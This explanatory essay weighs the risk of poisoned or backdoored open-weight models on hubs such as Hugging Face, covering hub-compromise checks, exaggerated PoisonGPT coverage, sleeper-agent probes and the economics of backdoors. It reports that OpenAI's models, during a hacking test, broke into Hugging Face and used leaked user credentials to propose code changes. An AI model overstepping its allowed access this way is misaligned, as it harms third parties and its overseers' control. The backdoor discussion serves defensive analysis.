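These numbers show how far a bad model could spread. They don't measure how far malicious models have spread, because Protect AI flags models regardless of intent. The flagged model with the most references, for example, was one that Hugging Face made to test its own software.

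A backdoor in a model's weights can pass to models fine-tuned from it, but malicious code in a pickle file usually won't, because the software writes a new file when it saves the new weights.

Nguyen and colleagues then looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files that used flagged models. None of the patterns included a check of where the model came from, and some developers had even switched on trust_remote_code when loading the model. This is good evidence that such checks are uncommon, but the method finds only the most frequent patterns, so it could miss a few developers who do check. It would also miss a company that checked its models in a separate system before any of this code ran.

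### If the hub itself is compromised

Most of these checks work only if the hub can be trusted. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, reached part of its production systems, and took internal data and credentials. The company didn't know at first whose agent it was. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models had done it during a test of their hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

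Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or apps. It describes the company's own software packages more definitely, as "verified clean". The difference makes sense because a company can compare its own software with a known good copy, but has no independent record of what its users meant to upload.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the models held leaked user credentials that gave them write access, and they proposed a change to a private code repository, but the proposal was closed without reaching any release. They were trying to solve the test, not to poison anyone's model. An intruder with the same access and a different aim might have replaced a popular model.

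Here is how each check would hold up against an intruder who fully controlled a hub:

| Check | What the intruder could do |
| --- | --- |
| Hash on the model's page | Change it to match the new file |
| Hash that the user saved earlier | Nothing, if the user compares it |
| Pinned version | Send different files, unless the user's software recalculates the hashes |
| Verified badge | Show it on any account |
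| Signature that the hub makes for the uploader | Possibly sign the new file, though the public log would record this |
| Signature that the publisher makes elsewhere | Nothing, unless the intruder also controls the publisher's login or key |

If someone breaks into the hub, users get the most protection from information the hub doesn't control, such as a hash on the developer's own website or a copy they downloaded before the break-in. They also have to check signatures on their own computers, because an intruder could make the hub display "verified" beside any model.

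An intruder could also delete a model's signature. As long as most models on Hugging Face are unsigned, few users would find a missing signature suspicious.

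## How strong is the case that the warnings are fearmongering?

Articles about poisoned models often end by advising readers to check where a model came from, and some then offer to sell a tool for it. This makes some developers distrust the whole subject. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the model-maker Eric Hartford tells readers that if they believe "the fear-mongering" about the Chinese company's models, they have been manipulated.

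The charge of fearmongering is about how people describe a danger, so it can be true even when the danger is real. A critic could support it by showing that a warning goes beyond what anyone has found or leaves out how rare the known cases are. A critic could also show that the people giving the warning profit from alarm, but this matters only if it has distorted what they say.

### How a demonstration became an "actual attack"

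The clearest exaggerations are about PoisonGPT, a model that Huynh and Hardouin edited in 2023 to give a false answer about the moon landing. Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) called it a proof of concept and a "promotional stunt". The model was downloaded a little over 40 times. Huynh, the chief executive of Mithril Security, told Vice he was fairly sure the people who downloaded it knew about the edit and wanted to study it. He thought nobody was likely to have used it in a product, and called the consequences minor.

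The article he and Hardouin wrote to announce the model was far more dramatic. They asked readers to imagine a state pushing a similar model to the top of Hugging Face's leaderboard and spreading misinformation worldwide, "shaking entire democracies". A model that gets one fact about the moon landing wrong is very little evidence that this could happen.

Others then described the experiment as if it were a malicious attack. The security-training company KnowBe4 used the headline *[Discovered] An evil new AI disinformation attack called 'PoisonGPT'*, although the text below it describes a proof of concept and mentions that Mithril was promoting a product. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* (2025), an entry in a widely cited list of risks, calls PoisonGPT "an actual attack" that bypassed Hugging Face's safety features. It is unclear which features OWASP means. Huynh and Hardouin wrote only that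 Hugging Face could, in theory, test models before accepting them, and that their model would have passed.

In July 2026, Mada wrote that this kind of attack had "already happened in the wild" and gave PoisonGPT as the example. In computer security, "in the wild" normally means that attackers have used a technique against real victims. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, more accurately lists PoisonGPT, by Huynh and Hardouin, as an exercise.

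Mada also cites OWASP's list as a separate reason to take the threat seriously, but the OWASP entry relies partly on PoisonGPT, so a reader could easily count one experiment as two pieces of evidence. SC Media's *Inside an AI supply chain meltdown*, part of a series about the OWASP list, also opens with PoisonGPT and says there were "No defenses". But Hugging Face already prevented strangers from uploading to EleutherAI's real account, so Mithril had to use a misspelled one.

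This happens with other attacks on AI too. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases, most of them from MITRE ATLAS. In some, academics had attacked a real or realistic system without malice, and it wasn't clear who else would want to. In others, a real attacker would have achieved nothing useful.

The complaint about missing base rates is weaker. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a Russian report on the poisoned chat templates found in November, gives both the number of repositories scanned, 3.27 million, and the number that were malicious, five. It also explains that chatting with the models that carried the Windows program does not infect a computer unless the user runs the suggested command. 黃's *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, a Hong Kong article whose headline warns of a "deadly Trojan", gives the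 same two numbers, but its opening says that all five models hid a remote-control program, when only two did.

Some of the people who give the strongest warnings also admit how little anyone has found. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) says there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. Kaplan looked for evidence that any state supplies its laboratories with backdoors and reported finding none. But Kaplan goes too far in claiming that "nobody" vets what people upload to hubs. Hugging Face scans every uploaded file for malware, although the claim is close to the truth about hidden behaviour in the weights.

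### The argument without the exaggeration

A more careful version of the warning has five premises:

1. Planting a hidden behaviour is cheap.
2. Many people download altered models that nobody has checked.
3. Existing tools can't reliably find a hidden behaviour.
4. Some attackers have a reason to use this method instead of an easier one.
5. The harm can be large.

Several experiments, including the one by Paxton-Fear that Digital Trends described, have shown that training a poisoned model can cost less than $100. That figure excludes much of the work of a real attack, because the attacker would also have to get the right people to download the model and use it for the right task.

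*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), a survey of people who work with AI, found that studies of poisoning and backdoors often let the attacker change an unrealistically large share of the training data. This is a good objection to experiments in which an outsider tampers with somebody else's data, but it has little force when the attacker uploads a finished fine-tuned model, because the attacker then chooses all the examples. The survey also confirmed that poisoning and backdoor attacks are possible in practice.

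Davi Ottenheimer, who writes the security blog flyingpenguin, focuses on the second and third premises in his reply to Semgrep. He argues that a hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new hash, so a company that has pinned its software to the original release will never load it. He also argues that signatures and control over account names solved this kind of problem for other software years ago.

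Ottenheimer's point holds for anyone who wants the original model. But someone looking for an uncensored or compressed version wants a new file, and legitimate versions have new hashes too, so this user can't tell from a hash which one to trust. Signatures could help, but few publishers use them. Ottenheimer's point therefore means that fewer people are at risk, but those who download derivatives still are.

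### Does having the weights make a model easier to check?

Analysts can read the suspicious parts of an ordinary program, but nobody can read a backdoor in a model's weights in the same way. Semgrep overstates this difference when it says that a company can take apart a program from a doubtful source and work out everything it does, but that nobody can do this with a model's weights. Computer scientists proved long ago that no general method can determine everything an arbitrary program will do, and analysts usually examine only the parts of a large program that look suspicious.

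flyingpenguin replies that every known detection method needs access to the weights or to the model's internal activity, so publishing the weights is what makes an audit possible. Ottenheimer cites the probes that Anthropic tested on its own sleeper agents, which separated misbehaviour from normal behaviour almost perfectly (an AUROC above 99 per cent).

The probe result shows that examiners can learn something useful from a model's weights. That result and the scanner Microsoft released five months before Semgrep's essay both contradict the idea that inspection is hopeless. But Anthropic tested its probes on backdoors it had built itself, and the research so far is consistent with Semgrep's narrower claim that no method is reliable against a backdoor aimed at one user.

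Ottenheimer adds that customers of closed models are worse off, because the provider can replace a model without telling them. He says this happened with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, and that the company later admitted to three unannounced changes that affected its behaviour. A provider could also, in principle, send a different model to a particular customer, which is much harder with published weights.

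This is a good answer to someone who recommends closed models as the safe alternative, but it doesn't make a poisoned download less dangerous. Semgrep doesn't recommend closed models either. Its essay says to worry about every model whose origins we can't understand, whichever country made it. A working draft on AI security policy by the security researcher Eric Rescorla (ekr, 2026) similarly says that hosted models require users to trust the provider with their data and with the answers, while local models are somewhat safer but may still behave maliciously if an untrusted party trained them.

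The two sides also disagree about a famous 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson. He described a compiler (a program that turns source code into a runnable program) that secretly added a backdoor to its output. It also added the backdoor to new versions of itself, so the malicious instructions no longer appeared in any source code. Semgrep concludes from this that inspecting something isn't enough, because we also have to trust everything that went into making it.

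Ottenheimer points out that another researcher, David Wheeler, later found a way to check for such a compiler. We compile the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then use the result to compile the same source code again. If the second result matches the suspect compiler exactly, the suspect contains nothing that isn't in its source code, unless the unrelated compiler has the same backdoor. For a model, Ottenheimer says, the equivalent would be to train it again from verified data, which is possible only if the developer has published both the weights and the data.

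The comparison fails at the last step, where the two results have to match. Huynh and Hardouin note that small random differences in hardware and software make it practically impossible to reproduce a model's exact weights, and that retraining a large model would often cost too much anyway. An examiner could still compare how the two models behave, but would again face the problem of not knowing the trigger. Most developers of popular open-weight models also don't publish their training data.

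In *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) says his main concern is that, without the training data, nobody can conclusively show that a model won't add backdoors to the code it generates. This is true and not alarmist. But it is equally true of American models whose training data is secret, and it leaves open whether the probability of a backdoor is one in ten or one in a million. Publishing the data wouldn't settle the matter either, because somebody would still have to find the bad documents in it.

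Ottenheimer agrees with Semgrep that the industry needs provenance and independent checks, but he objects that Semgrep presents a problem with unverified training as a problem with open weights. He has a point, because a closed model's training is at least as hard for outsiders to verify.

He is less fair about the evidence. He accuses Semgrep of confusing two Anthropic papers, the 250-document study, published with British partners, and *Sleeper Agents*. But Semgrep attributes the finding about a constant number of poisoned documents to the right study. It does wrongly describe the resulting behaviours as "persistent", which that study didn't establish for its main backdoor.

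### Hartford's defence of DeepSeek

Hartford is mainly angry about the US government's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, which he calls "a political hit piece disguised as science". He says that it contains no evidence of backdoors, spyware or data theft, but that it led people to claim online that DeepSeek's weights were spying for China.

In his best argument, Hartford separates three ways of using DeepSeek. People who use the company's app or online service send their prompts to China, which he accepts is a real concern. People who run the weights on their own computers send DeepSeek nothing. People who use another company's servers have to trust that company instead. He says the government conflated these cases by counting downloads of the weights while warning about national security.

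He also offers explanations for the results that don't require a backdoor. In his view, DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak because the company spent less on safety training, and they repeat Chinese government views because they learned from Chinese data under Chinese censorship. Both explanations are plausible.

Hartford is wrong, however, that the evaluators didn't compare DeepSeek with other open models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the four American models included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. It also reports that the evaluators ran DeepSeek's weights themselves instead of using the company's online service, so the results describe the models that people download. Hartford's essay calls gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak" but gives no test results. He is right that the comparison left out Llama, Mistral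 and older American models.

NIST, the agency responsible for the evaluation, says in its summary that security shortcomings and censorship "may pose risks" to developers, consumers and national security. It doesn't allege a backdoor, so Hartford's charge fits the people who turned the findings into a story about spying much better than it fits the evaluators. He says his conclusions about the government's motives are opinions.

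Hartford invites doubters to run DeepSeek at home and watch their network traffic, and predicts that they will see nothing leave the machine. He is almost certainly right, but the test can't distinguish a clean model from a poisoned one, because ordinary chat software sends nothing to an attacker with either. The model that ProjectDiscovery poisoned would also pass, because its attack needed both a trigger phrase and an agent that could run commands.

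His statement that weights "don't phone home" holds for private chat but not for an agent with tools. Kaplan compares such an agent to an employee who has access to a company's data and whose background nobody can check. The fifth premise, that the harm can be large, is therefore much stronger for agents. Hartford's essay doesn't discuss agents that run locally.

### What carries over from Lambert's essay

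*Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, an April 2026 Interconnects essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, is about a different risk from poisoned models. Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and critics feared that an open-weight equivalent would soon let many more people attack computer systems.

Lambert thinks these critics are wrong to treat the gap between open and closed models as fixed, and wrong to use one specific danger to argue against open models in general. He also estimates that running a model the size of Mythos would take about 100 specialised processors and cost around $10,000 a day, which means far fewer people could run it than download it.

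The argument about cost doesn't apply to poisoning, because the victim is the one who runs the poisoned model. In Lambert's case, the attacker runs the model and has to pay for the computing. The researchers' examples of poisoned models also ran on ordinary computers. A delay between closed and open models doesn't protect against poisoning either, because an attacker can poison an old model.

Lambert's request that fears about open models stay "very specific" does apply to poisoned models. If the warning is "Someone could hide a command in an uncensored GGUF model", people know what to check. "Open models are a security risk" is too broad to help them, since it covers millions of harmless files. Lambert also argues that a country that banned open models would lose its influence over them without stopping other countries from making them. A ban wouldn't stop anonymous uploads of poisoned copies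 either.

Lambert notes that similar alarms about GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023 faded. That is a reason to be sceptical of the people who raised them, but it is weak evidence about poisoned models, because the earlier fears concerned what users might do with a powerful model. He does accept that one fear about open models came true, because people use open image models to make sexual deepfakes.

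### Who gains from the warnings, and from dismissing them

Most of the companies that have demonstrated poisoned models sell some kind of protection. Mithril's article about PoisonGPT invited readers to join the waiting list for AICert, its certification tool. Hugging Face's head of communications told Vice that the article's framing worked "as an advertisement for their company". But she agreed with Mithril that users need to know where models and their training data come from, and that existing ways of examining a model can miss important behaviour.

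The commercial interest often shows more in the recommended solution than in the description of the danger. Mada ends by inviting readers to see AISLE's product. Kaplan says "exactly one thing" is left to rely on, which is monitoring what the model does, and Origin sells software for that. This goes too far, because limiting whom the assistant may email would also have stopped the theft in Kaplan's example.

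Rival AI laboratories may gain too, because people who distrust free models are more likely to pay for private ones. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) repeats a report, from one unnamed source, that every three to five months leading laboratories or their allies lobby the Trump administration to ban open-weight models. The lobbying Uren describes is mostly about cheap competition and the copying of American models, not hidden backdoors.

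People who play down the danger also have interests. Hartford makes uncensored models and says so at the end of his essay. Lambert's team makes OLMo, an open model that competes with Chinese ones, so he has had something to gain both from defending open models and from pointing out that many Western companies refuse to use models from China. He makes the second point in a passage that Willison quotes, and admits there that he is biased.

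The largest commercial interests favour open models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, describes a letter that Microsoft organised in July 2026 to defend them. It warns that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. The 235 companies that signed it include Nvidia, which sells the chips that run these models, and Amazon, which, like Microsoft, rents out computers to run them on. OpenAI signed later, which is evidence against the idea that every leading laboratory wants open models banned.

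Microsoft has also published a scanner for backdoored models and a new way to plant backdoors. It evidently doesn't regard warning about poisoned weights as an attack on open models. Chaos Labs says its own demonstration is "not doomerism" and not an argument for slowing down.

A vested interest makes someone's opinion less informative, but it doesn't make the opinion false. Suppose, for illustration, that a company selling model scanners would publish a warning with 95 per cent probability if the danger were serious, and 90 per cent if it weren't. The warning should then raise our odds that the danger is serious by a factor of only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, because the company would probably have published it either way.

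Kaplan published the model, the data generator and the training code, so anyone can run them and check the experiment without trusting Origin. A company's sales interest should make us doubt the claims that nobody can check, such as how many attackers are likely to use the method. Semgrep's statement that there is no public evidence of a real case of poisoning is more convincing than the same statement from Hartford, because it goes against Semgrep's interest. Semgrep had good reason to mention a case if it knew of one.

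Exaggerated warnings can also do harm. Uren writes that after the July break-in at Hugging Face, the company first tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack code. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending sensitive data to anyone else. A company that had banned every Chinese model for fear of backdoors could not have used GLM 5.2.

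### Would ordinary malware pay better?

The fourth premise, that some attackers have a reason to choose this method, is the most doubtful. A thief who can get someone to download a file can put a password stealer in it, which needs no training, trigger or agent and pays immediately. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* cites figures from the security company KELA, which counted at least 347 million stolen logins from about 3.9 million infected machines, an average of about 89 per machine.

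Researchers can study an attack for years without criminals adopting it. This appears to have happened with attacks that use the gradients of an AI intrusion detector to calculate how to disguise malicious network traffic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence of a real intruder doing this, since simple changes to the traffic, made without any knowledge of the detector, are more practical. The comparison is imperfect because a backdoored model is easier to use, as the attacker doesn't need access to the victim's system.

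Criminals on hubs also work too quickly to use a backdoor that waits to be triggered. In the late-November campaign of fake game-cheat pages, the attackers created more than 1,500 repositories in 11 hours, according to TechRadar. JFrog's researchers think the attackers had the next batch ready and expected each page to last a couple of days at most, which is long enough for a password stealer to make money.

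Here is a rough comparison for 1,000 people who download a malicious model. **The numbers are illustrative.** If 5 per cent of them run an attached script, a password stealer gets 50 victims within days. For a backdoor, suppose that 20 per cent connect the model to an agent, and use the earlier example's figures for survival, the trigger, permissions and going unnoticed. That gives

1,000 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 39

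victims over a year. A thief would choose the password stealer. But if 80 per cent of the downloaders used agents, the same backdoor would reach about 156 people. The economic objection therefore gets weaker as more people give models control of their computers. Even then, a thief could get much the same result by adding a few lines to the chat template, so backdoors in the weights will probably stay unattractive to ordinary criminals until hubs start checking templates properly.

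A reader who commented on *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* compared the Mir2k attack to the "Moldovan virus", an old Russian joke about a virus that asks the victim to delete the files. The reader expected attackers to find flaws that would let such malware start by itself. If they do, they will have even less reason to tamper with the weights.

The objection is much weaker for attackers who want something a password stealer can't provide. A fraudster who wants a company's filter to approve phishing emails gains more from a filter that reliably makes one mistake than from an infected laptop. Someone who wants a model to favour certain companies in its recommendations, a scenario on OWASP's list, has no use for malware. An attacker may also want to reach a network with no internet connection, where stolen passwords can't be sent out but flawed code can still spread with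 the organisation's software.

It also fails for intelligence services, which can wait years for one valuable target. Kaplan gives the example of Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the US National Security Agency designed and NIST approved in 2006. Encryption depends on random numbers that nobody else can predict. Anyone who knew a secret number linking this generator's two fixed constants could predict all its later output after seeing about 32 bytes.

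Two Microsoft researchers showed in 2007 that such a backdoor was possible. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 suggested that it was real, and NIST withdrew the generator the next year. In the meantime, somebody had replaced the constant in Juniper firewalls, apparently to use the same weakness for their own spying. Kaplan doesn't claim that all of this is confirmed. But for six years, a sceptic could have said accurately that there was no public evidence of a planted backdoor.

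The example gives more reason to suspect powerful organisations than hobbyists. The agency designed the generator and got it into products through an official standard, which is closer to a laboratory poisoning its own release than to a stranger uploading a fine-tune. Researchers found the weakness by studying a short mathematical specification. A model has billions of numbers and no specification that explains them, so a similar backdoor in its weights could stay hidden for longer.
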